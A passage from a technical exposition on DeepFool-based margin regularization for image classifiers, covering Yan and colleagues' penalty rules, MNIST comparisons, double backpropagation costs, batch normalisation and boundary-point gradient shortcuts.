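Misclassified examples keep their penalty as before. The original rule, which averages over all examples, is called AVG. With ten classes and a batch of 100, MIN penalises at most ten correctly classified images. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a batch of 32, most images are the only one of their class in the batch, so nearly all the exclusions come from the 20% condition, which leaves about six images.

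Yan and colleagues combined these two rules with three shrinkage functions: linear (LIN, $R(t) = t$), exponential (EXP, $R(t) = e^t$) and inverse (INV, $R(t) = 1/(1-t)$). For a correctly classified example with norm $s$, INV gives a penalty of $1/(1 + cs)$, which falls more slowly than the exponential at large distances. At the values of $c$ that worked best with AVG on MNIST, an example at distance 0.5 has 20 times the weight of one at distance 2 under EXP and nine times under INV. For misclassified examples, INV goes to infinity as $ds$ approaches 1, so they cut off norms above a threshold.

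### A test on two rectangles

To compare these choices, Yan and colleagues trained linear classifiers with the penalty alone on artificial two-dimensional data. They drew 200 training examples for each class from a tall, thin rectangle. The first coordinate was close to −1 for one class and close to 1 for the other. The second ranged from −4 to 2 for the first class and from −2 to 4 for the second. The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between the rectangles, about 1 away from every example.

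AVG with the linear function gave a boundary roughly perpendicular to the line between the class means, (−1, −1) and (1, 1), as the derivation predicts. The exact perpendicular through the origin misclassifies about a sixth of each class, but the average signed distance to it is about 1.41, compared with 1 for the vertical line. The linear penalty is therefore lower for the diagonal boundary, even though it classifies worse than the vertical one.

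AVG with the exponential or the inverse function gave better boundaries, and MIN gave nearly optimal ones. We can calculate the improvement from the exponential by treating the rectangles as line segments. With $c = d = 1$, the exponential penalty is smallest for a boundary about 15 degrees from the vertical. That boundary classifies everything correctly, but the closest example is only about 0.45 away. With $c = d = 5$, the boundary is just under 4 degrees from the vertical.

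### The link to support vector machines

The hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) is the linear classifier that separates two classes without error and maximises the smallest distance from any training example to the boundary. According to Yan and colleagues, it is a special case of their 2019 method under these conditions:

- the model is linear and can separate the training data;
- the loss consists of the MIN rule with the linear function, plus weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights), without the classification loss;
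- every batch contains the whole training set, and the current model classifies all of it correctly.

They say that the equivalence is easy to verify but do not give a proof. It holds for the direction of the boundary, but its position needs an extra condition. With $\|w\| = 1$, the smallest distances in the two classes are $\min_+ (w \cdot x) + b$ and $-\max_- (w \cdot x) - b$. The MIN rule adds them up, and $b$ cancels again:

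$$\min_{+} (w \cdot x) - \max_{-} (w \cdot x).$$

This is the width of the gap between the classes in direction $w$. Maximising it gives the SVM's direction, but every position inside the gap gives the same value, whereas the SVM's boundary is in the middle. The 20% condition corrects this only when the boundary is so close to one class that no example of the other is among the nearest 20%. The boundary matches the SVM's exactly if the penalty applies only to the one example nearest the boundary, whichever class it is in. Weight decay doesn't affect the boundary here, because shrinking $w$ and $b$ together leaves every distance unchanged.

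The exponential also leads to the SVM, even with averaging. Let $s_k$ be the signed distance of example $k$ and let $s_{\min}$ be the smallest. Minimising the average of $e^{-c s_k}$ over $n$ examples is the same as maximising

$$-\frac{1}{c} \ln \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_k e^{-c s_k} \Big),$$

which always lies between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\min} + (\ln n)/c$. As $c$ grows, it approaches the smallest distance, and the boundary approaches that of the SVM, including its position. This is why the tilt on the rectangles shrinks as $c$ rises. For $n = 100$ and $c = 2$, however, $(\ln n)/c$ is 2.3, which is larger than most margins on MNIST. At such settings, the exponential penalty still depends on many examples.

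### The comparison on MNIST

Yan and colleagues then trained a network with two hidden layers of 800 units on MNIST, this time with the classification loss included. They searched for the best $\lambda$, $c$ and $d$ for each combination of rule and shrinkage function and ran each combination five times. The table gives the average error on unaltered test images.

| Rule | Function | λ | c | d | Test error |
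|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | – | – | – | 1.79% |
| AVG | LIN | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.26% |
| AVG | INV | 32 | 4 | 2 | 1.18% |
| AVG | EXP | 32 | 2 | 2 | 0.94% |
| MIN | LIN | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.28% |
| MIN | INV | 32 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.97% |
| MIN | EXP | 32 | 2 | 1 | 0.90% |

The choice of function, LIN or EXP, had a larger effect than the choice between AVG and MIN. Replacing LIN with EXP lowered the error by 1.32 percentage points under AVG, while replacing AVG with MIN lowered it by 0.98 points under LIN and 0.04 points under EXP. The standard deviations over the five runs were 0.02 and 0.03 points, so the evidence that MIN improves on AVG under EXP is weak. This may be because EXP already gives distant examples little weight, so switching to MIN changes the loss less.

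AVG with LIN did worse than no penalty, which Yan and colleagues take as proof that treating all examples equally can hurt. But a small enough $\lambda$ would have brought the error back to the no-penalty level of about 1.79%, so their search grid cannot have contained one that small. The result shows that the linear penalty is harmful at the strengths they tried, but leaves open whether a weaker one would have helped slightly.

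### Varying c and λ on LeNet

In their 2018 paper, Yan and colleagues tested how the constants affect accuracy and robustness by fine-tuning LeNet on MNIST with $c$ between 5 and 45, $\lambda$ at 5, 15 or 25, and $d$ fixed at 5. A larger $c$ gave higher accuracy on unaltered images but lower robustness. A very small $c$, such as 5, could give high robustness but low accuracy. A larger $\lambda$ gave the penalty more weight in the total loss.

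The effect of $c$ follows from the weight $c\,e^{-ct}$. LeNet's average relative norm before fine-tuning was 0.205, and for an example at that distance the weight is 1.8 with $c = 5$, 0.15 with $c = 25$ and 0.004 with $c = 45$. With $c = 5$, the penalty pushes nearly every example away from the boundary and competes with the classification loss. With $c = 45$, it acts only on the few examples that are unusually close to the boundary, and the typical margin barely changes.

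In another test, the penalty changed the weights of only one LeNet layer at a time. Changing the first fully connected layer worked best. Yan and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that this layer is the most redundant, with many weights the network can do without.

### Smallest margin or average margin

The MIN rule assumes that the smallest margin matters most. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the average margin matters more for resistance to attacks. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The smallest margin rose steadily towards that of the SVM, as theory predicts, while the average margin fell. Both trends continued after the training error had reached zero. Wu and Yu saw the same pattern in deeper networks on CIFAR-10, where they could only estimate the margins.

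Their own penalty rewards a larger average distance for correctly classified examples, but distance above a cap does not count, so that outliers do not dominate. Yan and colleagues used the exponential to address the same problem.

*Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers* (Olfat and Aswani, 2018) constructs a case in which the examples far from the boundary carry useful information. The training set contains (1, 2) and (10, 0) in one class and (−1, −2) and (−10, 0) in the other. New data also include (1, −2) in the first class and (−1, 2) in the second, which are missing from the training set by chance. The SVM's weights are (1/5, 2/5), so it gives (1, −2) a score of −0.6 and misclassifies it. Adding a reward for the average score changes the weights to (11/15, 2/15), which raises the score to about 0.47 and classifies the point correctly. The smallest distance from a training example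 to the boundary falls from 2.24 to 1.34. The rectangles example supports the opposite conclusion, and in both cases the researchers designed the data to make their point.

Yan and colleagues raised the same issue with Ding and colleagues' MMA training, which maximises the average margin. MMA networks reached at most 89.4% accuracy on unaltered images, against about 95.8% for ordinary training, and Yan and colleagues blamed the averaging. Their own MNIST results make this explanation doubtful, since averaging with the exponential gave an error of 0.94%, close to the best in the table. MMA training also differs in other ways, including how it computes the gradient of the margin.

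An attacker with a fixed budget succeeds on every example whose margin is below that budget, so accuracy under attack depends on the share of examples above it. Neither the smallest margin nor the average margin is quite the right statistic for robustness. One example very close to the boundary determines the smallest margin but affects accuracy on only one image, and a few very distant examples can raise the average without protecting any others. Yan and colleagues suggest averaging with the exponential for robustness and the MIN rule with the exponential for accuracy. The MNIST comparison reports only the error on unaltered images, so it cannot confirm the advice about robustness.

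## Backpropagating through the attack, and what the second derivatives cost

Training with the penalty requires the derivative of the perturbation norm with respect to every weight. DeepFool computes each step from the logit gap and the gap's gradient with respect to the input, and both depend on the weights. The weight update therefore contains the derivative of a gradient, which ordinary training doesn't require.

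### The gradient of a single step

After one step, the perturbation norm is the linearised distance. Let $f$ be the logit gap of a correctly classified example, and let $g$ stand from here on for its input gradient $\nabla_x f$ rather than for the gap itself. Then $d = f / \|g\|$, and the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta d = \frac{1}{\|g\|} \nabla_\theta f \;-\; \frac{f}{\|g\|^2} \, M^\top u, \qquad u = \frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad M = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x \, \partial \theta}.$$

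The matrix $M$ is the mixed second derivative, with one row per input value and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the input gradient changes with one weight. The product $M^\top u$ is the gradient of $\|g\|$ with respect to the weights.

The first term increases the distance by raising the logit gap, and it needs only first derivatives. The second increases the distance by making the gap less sensitive to the input. The shrinkage function multiplies the whole vector by a number that depends on the example, so it does not change the balance between the two terms.

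In the linear example with weights (3, 4) and input (2, 1), $M$ is the identity matrix because the input gradient is the weight vector itself. The first term is (2, 1)/5 = (0.4, 0.2). The second subtracts (10/25)·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32), which leaves (0.16, −0.12). This is perpendicular to (3, 4), so a small step along it rotates the weight vector without lengthening it. A step along the first term alone would also lengthen the weight vector, and lengthening it does not move the boundary.

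### Double backpropagation

For a deep network, $M$ is far too large to compute. The small fully connected network that Yan and colleagues used on MNIST in 2018 has 784 inputs and 469,160 weights and biases, so $M$ would have about 368 million entries for each training image and take up 1.5 gigabytes in the usual 32-bit format.

The update needs only the product $M^\top u$, however, and this is an ordinary gradient. If $u$ is held constant, $M^\top u$ is the derivative of the single number $u \cdot g$ with respect to the weights. Backpropagation can compute it in the usual way if the calculation of $g$ is itself a recorded sequence of operations. This is double backpropagation, and for one step it works as follows:

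1. Run a forward pass to get $f$, and store the intermediate values.
2. Run a backward pass from $f$ to the input to get $g$, and record the operations of this pass too.
3. Compute $d = f/\|g\|$ and the penalty.
4. Run a backward pass from the penalty, first through the recorded operations of step 2 and then through those of step 1.

Each weight matrix appears twice in the recorded calculation, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. The last step adds the contributions from both, giving both terms of the formula at once. The whole calculation takes roughly four passes through the network, compared with two for an ordinary training step.

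### Several steps in a row

With several steps, the later points also depend on the weights. The first step moves the input to $x^{(1)}$, and a different set of weights would have moved it somewhere else. The derivative of each point therefore includes the derivative of the point before it:

$$\frac{d x^{(i+1)}}{d\theta} = \left( I + \frac{\partial r^{(i)}}{\partial x^{(i)}} \right) \frac{d x^{(i)}}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial r^{(i)}}{\partial \theta}.$$

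The last term contains the mixed second derivative at $x^{(i)}$. The matrix in brackets contains the second derivative of $f$ with respect to the input, and the algorithm multiplies these matrices over the steps. The input $x^{(0)}$ is fixed, so its derivative is zero.

To see the effect in the circle example, let the boundary function be $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - \theta$, with a single weight $\theta$ currently equal to 1. The margin of the input (2, 0) is $2 - \sqrt{\theta}$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is −0.5. The table leaves out the overshoot.

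| DeepFool steps | Perturbation norm | Derivative with respect to θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.975 | −0.445 |
| 3 | 0.9997 | −0.4985 |
| Exact margin | 1 | −0.5 |

One step gives only half of the correct derivative, while three steps give nearly all of it. These values account for how each point depends on the earlier steps. If we instead treated each step's starting point as fixed and added up the separate derivatives, we would get −0.65 after two steps and −1.14 after three.

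Backpropagation applies the formula in reverse, from the final perturbation back to the first step. Because it needs the first step's stored values last, the training program must keep the recorded forward and backward passes of every step in memory, and memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Yan and colleagues compare the procedure to training a recursive network, which applies the same weights several times in a row.

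### ReLU networks and the activation pattern

Yan and colleagues illustrate the input gradient with a two-class network that has one layer of ReLU units:

$$f(x) = w_1^\top \max(W_0^\top x + b_0, \, 0) + b_1, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_0 \, (p \otimes w_1).$$

Each column of $W_0$ holds the input weights of one unit, and $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $p$ is the activation pattern, with a 1 for each unit whose output is positive and a 0 for the others. So the input gradient is a sum of the active units' columns, weighted by $w_1$.

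The input gradient depends on the weights directly, through $W_0$ and $w_1$, and indirectly, through the pattern $p$. The entries of $p$ are zeros and ones, and a tiny change in the weights doesn't change them unless some unit is exactly at its threshold. The derivative of $p$ is therefore zero almost everywhere, and double backpropagation treats $p$ as a constant. The biases $b_0$ affect the input gradient only by switching units on or off, so they contribute only to the first term of the formula.

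This derivative is correct, but it omits what happens when a unit switches. The one-input ReLU network described earlier is $f(x) = 2 - x - 6\max(0, -x - b)$ with $b = 0.5$. At $x = -0.45$, the last unit is inactive, the gap is 2.45 and the slope is −1, so DeepFool returns a distance of 2.45. The derivative of this distance with respect to $b$ is zero, but lowering $b$ to 0.4 switches the unit on. The gap becomes 2.15 and the slope 5, so DeepFool returns 0.43. The true margin changes much less, from 0.55 to 0.43. The penalty's gradient doesn't reflect this jump, and it doesn't push $b$ upward, which would increase the true margin.

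The constant pattern also simplifies the chain over several steps, because the second derivative of $f$ with respect to the input is zero within one linear region. The matrix in brackets then becomes $I - uu^\top$, and multiplying by it removes the component along the current input gradient. Shifting the starting point in that direction does not change where the step ends, because the step ends on the same flat approximation of the boundary. If successive input gradients are nearly parallel, the earlier steps therefore contribute little to the weight gradient, and the weights active at the last step determine most of it.

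### The reverse network of 2018

In their first implementation, Yan and colleagues avoided relying on a framework to differentiate its own backward pass. They built a second network, the "reverse" network, whose forward pass does the same arithmetic as the backward pass of the classifier. Its input is a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and zeros elsewhere, and its output is the input gradient of that class's score. Each layer of the classifier has a counterpart:

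- a fully connected layer becomes multiplication by the transposed weight matrix;
- a ReLU layer becomes multiplication by the stored activation pattern;
- a convolution becomes a transposed convolution with the same filters;
- a pooling layer becomes an unpooling layer, which sends each value back to the position it came from.

The classifier and the reverse network share their weights. Chaining them with a rescaling by the norm gives one DeepFool step, and repeating the chain gives the whole attack. An ordinary first-order backward pass through the resulting network computes the mixed second derivatives.

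Max-pooling caused an error here. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each window. If the window moves by less than its width, neighbouring windows overlap and may keep the same value. For example, with the values (1, 5, 2), a window of two and a stride of one, both windows return 5. If the loss has derivatives of 0.3 and 0.4 with respect to the two outputs, the correct derivative for the middle value is their sum, 0.7. According to Yan and colleagues, the unpooling layers in TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras kept only one of the two numbers. The errors can accumulate from layer to layer and make the result differ greatly from the real DeepFool perturbation, especially in deep networks.

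Yan and colleagues released a patch for this problem. The problem does not arise in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of *deepdefense.pytorch*, where the pooling windows are two wide and move by two, so they do not overlap. The ImageNet networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, both have overlapping windows.

The reverse network also requires separate code for every architecture. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, complicates this further because the reverse network must switch off the same units as the forward pass. The released code contains a partly written reverse network for NIN, one of the two CIFAR-10 architectures, but selecting it stops the program with an error message saying that dropout support is unfinished.

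By 2019, Yan and colleagues had switched to automatic differentiation in PyTorch, which can record its backward pass on request and then differentiate it. This removes the need for a hand-written reverse network and avoids the unpooling error.

### One training update and its pass count

The following pseudocode shows one update for either implementation. Its loop is for correctly classified examples. Misclassified examples use the variant that targets the true class.

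```
run a forward pass on the batch and compute the cross-entropy loss
for each example x in the batch:
    c = predicted class;  point = x;  total = 0
    repeat at most u times:
        logits = forward pass at point                    (recorded)
        for each candidate class k:
            f_k = logits[c] - logits[k]
            g_k = gradient of f_k with respect to point   (recorded)
        l = the class with the smallest |f_k| / norm(g_k)
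        r = -f_l * g_l / norm(g_l)^2
        point = point + r;  total = total + r
        stop if the label at x + 1.02 * total is not c
    add the penalty for norm(1.02 * total) to the loss
run a backward pass from the loss to the weights, through all records
update the weights
```

The table shows how many passes *deepdefense.pytorch* makes to compute the penalty for one correctly classified image. The code computes gradients for all ten classes at every step, and the last column is for the case where it uses all five steps.

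| Pass | Per step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, for the logits | 1 | 5 |
| Forward, for the activation patterns | 1 | 5 |
| Forward, to check the label | 1 | 5 |
| Reverse network, once per class | 10 | 50 |
| Final backward pass through the logits | 1 | 5 |
| Final backward pass through the reverse network | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 24 | 120 |

The classification loss adds two passes, for a total of 122, compared with two for ordinary training. The second forward pass in each step repeats the first, and the code could avoid it by reusing the stored values. The per-class gradients account for most of the rest. A misclassified image needs gradients only for its predicted and true classes, and takes eight passes per step.

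The loop ends early if every image in the group has changed its label. The code stops perturbing an image once its label changes, but keeps running it through the network until the loop ends. With three steps instead of five, the penalty takes 72 passes.

A different implementation could do less work and get the same result, because the choice of the nearest class, like the activation pattern, has zero derivative almost everywhere. The program can find the nearest class with nine unrecorded backward passes, then repeat the backward pass for that class alone with recording. This takes 14 passes per step instead of 24 and stores the record for one class instead of ten.

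### Batch normalisation

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer subtracts the batch mean from each unit's output and divides by the batch standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. An image's logits, and therefore its DeepFool perturbation, depend on the other images in the batch.

As an extreme example, suppose the batch contains two images, a unit's outputs for them are 3 and 1, and the sign of the normalised output decides the class. The batch mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are 1 and −1. If an attack lowers the first output to 1.5, the mean falls to 1.25 and the standard deviation to 0.25, so the normalised values are still 1 and −1. The first image changes class only when its output falls below the other image's, which requires a change of 2. If the second output were 2.5, a change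 of 0.5 would be enough. With a fixed mean of 2, the required change is 1, whatever else is in the batch.

In a real batch, a single neighbour has less influence. But DeepFool perturbs all images at once, so the batch statistics shift at every step and the boundary moves during the attack. The network uses fixed statistics at test time, so the distance measured in training would also be to a different classifier's boundary. Yan and colleagues concluded that the network generally has to be deterministic during the attack.

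One of their two remedies was to replace batch normalisation with group normalisation in some networks. Group normalisation computes the mean and variance within each image over groups of channels (here 32 per group), so the perturbation of an image depends only on that image. They found that the replacement had little effect on the error rate of the baseline networks.

For their CIFAR-10 experiments with two residual networks and a DenseNet, they instead froze the batch normalisation layers in both training and testing. *deepdefense.pytorch* does the same for its one network with batch normalisation. The frozen layers use averages from earlier training, and the optimiser does not update their parameters. A frozen layer only multiplies by one constant and adds another, so its counterpart in the reverse network is a single multiplication.

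Freezing requires an already trained network, because otherwise there are no suitable averages to freeze. Yan and colleagues started from trained versions of these three networks. Group normalisation works from a random start, but it divides by a quantity that depends on the input, so the network is no longer linear within a region of constant activation pattern and its second derivatives with respect to the input are no longer zero.

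### The measured cost

In 2019, Yan and colleagues reported that an epoch with their penalty usually took 6 to 14 times as long as one of ordinary cross-entropy training and needed 2 to 4 times the GPU memory. The ratio depended on the architecture, but they did not list it for each network.

These ratios are much lower than the pass counts for the 2018 code. Early stopping probably explains part of the difference, since the baseline networks needed only one to three steps on the small datasets. A GPU also processes ten copies of a small batch in much less than ten times the time it takes to process one. Both kinds of training spend the same time loading images and the same memory on weights, which lowers the ratios further. The 2019 implementation may also have computed fewer gradients per step. Fixed-radius adversarial training takes extra passes too, but it needs only first derivatives.

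Because the penalty slows training, Yan and colleagues recommend training the network normally first and then fine-tuning it with the penalty. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned trained networks published by others for at most 10 epochs (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) or 20 epochs (SENet-50, a residual network that also learns to reweight its channels). Each epoch with the penalty takes 6 to 14 times as long as an ordinary one, so ten take as long as 60 to 140 ordinary epochs. That is comparable to training a ResNet-50 from scratch, which commonly takes about 90 epochs.

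The advice saves less on CIFAR-10, where Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the larger networks for up to 400 epochs, more than the 160 they allowed for a LeNet trained from scratch with the penalty. At the reported ratios, 400 epochs correspond to between 2,400 and 5,600 ordinary epochs. In 2018, when robustness was their main aim, they used far fewer, as few as one for ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

### Second derivatives in current frameworks

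Double backpropagation is now a routine feature of automatic differentiation. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), which trains a language model by differentiating through the model's own gradient updates, describes the overhead of computing gradients of gradients as minimal. A perturbation-norm penalty should pose no special difficulty for networks built from convolutions and ReLU units, since the 2019 experiments already used double backpropagation.

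Attention layers are harder to differentiate twice. They are the main component of transformers, which many recent image classifiers use, and they compute a score for every pair of tokens (for images, small patches). Frameworks usually run them with specialised GPU programs, called kernels, that avoid storing all the scores. The common kernels have a hand-written backward pass but no implemented derivative of that pass. In a PyTorch forum thread titled *RuntimeError*, a user who tried to compute second derivatives of a GPT model reported that the program stopped with the message that the derivative of the attention kernel's backward pass "is not implemented".

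Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) confirm in *FlashBoB* that none of the accelerated versions of PyTorch's standard attention function supports double backpropagation. Users have to use the "math" version instead, which consists of ordinary differentiable operations and stores the full table of attention scores. The `sdpa_kernel` setting selects the version, though PyTorch's documentation warns that this setting may change.

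The fallback also slows computations that don't need second derivatives. When Givans and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a language model, with an optimiser that needs second derivatives at every tenth update, the ordinary part of each update took about 4.9 seconds with the math version and 2.3 seconds with the accelerated one. A program can limit this slowdown by using the accelerated version wherever it doesn't need second derivatives. With a perturbation-norm penalty, that covers the classification loss and the label checks, but not the recorded DeepFool steps.

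Givans and colleagues wrote a kernel for the missing operation. It computes the same kind of product as $M^\top u$, for one attention layer, without storing the table of scores. The advantage over the math version depends strongly on the number of tokens:

| Tokens | PyTorch math version | FlashBoB |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.82 ms | 0.94 ms |
| 1,024 | 17.66 ms | 2.57 ms |
| 4,096 | 265.67 ms | 25.80 ms |
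| 8,192 | out of memory | 95.11 ms |

These times are for a single layer with a batch of four on an 80-gigabyte GPU. *GradMem* (2026), another method that differentiates through gradient steps in a language model, also identifies double backpropagation through attention as its main computational burden. A custom implementation cut its backward pass from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds at 1,024 tokens, and its peak memory from about 60 to 30 gigabytes.

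A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into 16 by 16 patches gives 196 tokens. At that length, the math version of attention is probably adequate for a perturbation-norm penalty, though it takes perhaps twice as long as a specialised kernel for the double backward pass. This changes quickly at higher resolutions, because the table of attention scores grows with the square of the number of tokens. Doubling the image's width and height gives 784 tokens and a table 16 times as large, and the penalty requires computing such a table in every attention layer at every DeepFool step.

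## Shortcuts that avoid second derivatives

The weight update contains the mixed second derivative because the linearised distance, $f/\|g\|$, has the input gradient $g$ in its denominator. Elsayed and colleagues avoid it by treating the denominator as a constant during backpropagation, which gives only an approximate gradient. Ding and colleagues, and two later groups, first find the boundary point and then compute an ordinary weight gradient there. This gives the exact gradient of the margin if the point is the nearest one on the boundary.

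### Holding the denominator constant

For a training example with true class $y$, Elsayed and colleagues compute the following penalty for each competing class $j$, and then take the sum or the maximum over the classes:

$$\max\left\{0,\; \gamma - \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{10^{-6} + \|\nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x)\|_q}\right\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the target distance from each example to the decision boundary, $q$ denotes the dual norm, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. For a misclassified example, the fraction is negative, so the penalty is larger than $\gamma$ and falls as the boundary moves towards the example.

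The program recomputes the norm in the denominator at every forward pass, so the penalty is always computed from the current linearised distance. The backward pass treats the norm as a constant. This stop-gradient removes the second term in the formula for $\nabla_\theta d$ and leaves $\nabla_\theta f / \|g\|$.

With one competing class, the calculation takes about three passes: a forward pass, a backward pass to the input, and a backward pass from the loss to the weights. Double backpropagation takes one more. Elsayed and colleagues used all nine competing classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they used only the one with the highest score, because adding more increased the computation without improving the results. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy on the same GPU. Going from cross-entropy's two passes to three would add 50%, within this range.

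In the linear example with weights (3, 4), input (2, 1) and zero bias, the full gradient of the margin was (0.16, −0.12). The stop-gradient shortcut keeps only the first term of the formula, (0.4, 0.2), so following it also lengthens the weights. The table compares two steps of the same length, 0.447.

| Update | New weights | Logit gap | Gradient norm | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
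| Full gradient | (3.358, 3.732) | 10.447 | 5.020 | 2.081 |
| Stop-gradient | (3.4, 4.2) | 11 | 5.404 | 2.036 |

The stop-gradient step raises the logit gap more than twice as much, but it raises the margin less than half as much.

If training continues in very small steps, both versions reach a margin of 2.2. The full gradient turns the weights from (3, 4) to (4, 3) without changing their length. The stop-gradient version takes them to (10, 7.5), which gives the same boundary but with a weight norm of 12.5 and a logit gap of 27.5. The weights move a distance of 7.8 instead of 1.4. A longer weight vector also turns less with each update, so progress slows.

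The same thing happens in deeper networks. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by $s$ multiplies the logits and the input gradients by $s^L$, so the linearised distance stays the same. Its full gradient is therefore always perpendicular to the weight vector. The dot product of the stop-gradient version of the gradient with the weight vector is $L$ times the linearised distance, so each update for a correctly classified example also scales up the logits. Weight decay counteracts this growth.

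When the model has a bias term, the shortcut can even reduce the margin. For example, if $x = 1$ and $f(x) = wx + b$ with $w = 1$ and $b = 2$, the gap is 3, the boundary is at −2, and the margin is 3. The stop-gradient version of the gradient with respect to $(w, b)$ is (1, 1), and adding 0.5 times this gradient gives $w = 1.5$ and $b = 2.5$. The gap rises to 4, but the boundary moves to about −1.67 and the margin falls to about 2.67. The full gradient is (−2, 1), so a step along it would lower $w$.

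### The gradient at the boundary point

The margin itself has a gradient that needs no second derivatives at all. Let $x^*$ be the boundary point nearest to $x$ in the l2 norm, $d = \|x^* - x\|$ the margin, and $g^*$ the input gradient at $x^*$. When a weight $\theta_j$ changes, $x^*$ moves, but the logit gap there stays at zero. Differentiating $f(x^*(\theta); \theta) = 0$ gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j}(x^*) + g^* \cdot \frac{\partial x^*}{\partial \theta_j} = 0.$$

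The path from $x$ to its nearest boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary, and the gap falls along it, so $x^* - x = -d\, g^*/\|g^*\|$. The margin changes only through the part of the movement of $x^*$ that lies along this direction:

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \theta_j} = -\frac{g^*}{\|g^*\|} \cdot \frac{\partial x^*}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

Combining the two equations gives

$$\nabla_\theta d = \frac{\nabla_\theta f(x^*)}{\|g^*\|}.$$

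This is an ordinary weight gradient at the boundary point, divided by a number. The sign makes sense because if an update raises the gap at $x^*$ above zero, the network classifies $x^*$ correctly and the boundary has moved farther from the input.

In the linear example, the boundary point is (0.8, −0.6), and the gradient of $f$ with respect to the weights at that point is the same vector. Dividing it by 5 gives (0.16, −0.12), which equals the full gradient.

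Ding and colleagues published this result in 2018, but their formula appears to lack a minus sign. Their loss is the negative of the logit gap, and they state that the gradient of the margin is a positive multiple of the gradient of that loss. For the linear example, this would give (−0.16, 0.12), but a step of length 0.447 in that direction lowers the margin from 2 to 1.90. The error is in the last line of their proof, where a multiplier that must be negative comes out positive. Their algorithm correctly lowers the loss at the boundary point, so the error does not affect their training. Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, derived the gradient independently and noted that the two versions agree "up to a sign difference".

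Ding's formula assumes a smooth norm, which excludes l-infinity. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the formula holds for every $l_p$ norm from $p = 1$ to infinity if the denominator is the dual norm of $g^*$. In the linear example, the l-infinity boundary point is (4/7, −3/7) and the dual norm is 7, so the gradient is (4/49, −3/49), or about (0.082, −0.061). Differentiating the l-infinity margin, $(2w_1 + w_2)/(w_1 + w_2)$, gives the same gradient.

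### What the second derivatives were estimating

The full gradient of the linearised distance is a first-order approximation of the boundary-point formula. Expanding the weight gradient around $x$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta f(x^*) \approx \nabla_\theta f(x) + M^\top (x^* - x).$$

The linearised perturbation is $x^* - x \approx -(f/\|g\|)\,u$. Substituting this and using $\|g\|$ in place of $\|g^*\|$ gives

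$$\frac{\nabla_\theta f(x^*)}{\|g^*\|} \approx \frac{1}{\|g\|}\nabla_\theta f(x) - \frac{f}{\|g\|^2} M^\top u,$$

which is exactly the formula that double backpropagation computes. The second derivatives therefore serve to predict, from the training example, what the weight gradient will be at the boundary. The stop-gradient version skips the prediction and uses the weight gradient at the training example itself.

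The prediction is exact for a linear model. It is also exact for a ReLU network if the nearest boundary point lies in the same linear region as the input, because the weight gradient then changes linearly between the two points. Otherwise, the prediction can be far off.

The circle example shows the size of the errors. Let the boundary function be $a(x_1^2 + x_2^2) - 1$, where the only weight, $a$, equals 1. The margin of the input (2, 0) is $2 - 1/\sqrt{a}$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is 0.5. The table gives three estimates of this derivative after one, two and three DeepFool steps. The second column uses double backpropagation through all the steps. The third uses backpropagation that treats the input gradient at each step as a constant but still accounts for the movement of the points. The last uses the boundary-point formula at the point DeepFool has reached.

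| DeepFool steps | Full gradient | Constant input gradients | Boundary-point formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.625 | 0.5125 |
| 3 | 0.4985 | 0.5125 | 0.5002 |

The boundary-point formula is the most accurate in every row. It needs one more forward and backward pass at the final point but no record of the earlier steps, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. Since the search needs only first derivatives, a transformer can also use the fast attention kernels that don't support double backpropagation.

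Holding the input gradients constant gives a derivative that is twice the correct value after one step but nearly correct after three. Each term this shortcut drops is proportional to the logit gap at the start of its step, and that gap falls from 3 to 0.56 to 0.05 over the three steps. The errors from the early steps cancel in this example because all three steps lie on one line. If the input gradient changed direction between steps, some of the error would remain.

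### When the formula holds

Ding and colleagues assume that the nearest boundary point is unique and that the function is smooth around it. The first assumption fails for an input at the centre of a circular boundary, because every boundary point is equally close. For ReLU networks, they prove the weaker result that some direction in weight space lowers the loss at the boundary point and thereby increases the margin.

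Both assumptions matter less in practice than the quality of the search. Xu and colleagues point out that the formula also holds at a boundary point that is the nearest only within its own neighbourhood. In that case, the formula gives the rate at which that part of the boundary moves away from the input, and the margin may not change at all. In the one-input ReLU example, the boundary lies at −1 and at 2, and DeepFool finds the point at 2 from an input at 0. Moving that point to 3 leaves the margin at 1, the distance to −1.

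If the search stops at a boundary point $p$ where the perturbation is not perpendicular to the boundary, as DeepFool often does on residual networks, the update direction is still $\nabla_\theta f(p)$. Only its scale is uncertain. Ding's formula includes the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the input gradient, which Xu's omits. The two formulas agree at the nearest boundary point, where the cosine is 1, but differ by a factor of seven when the cosine is 0.14.

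### MMA training

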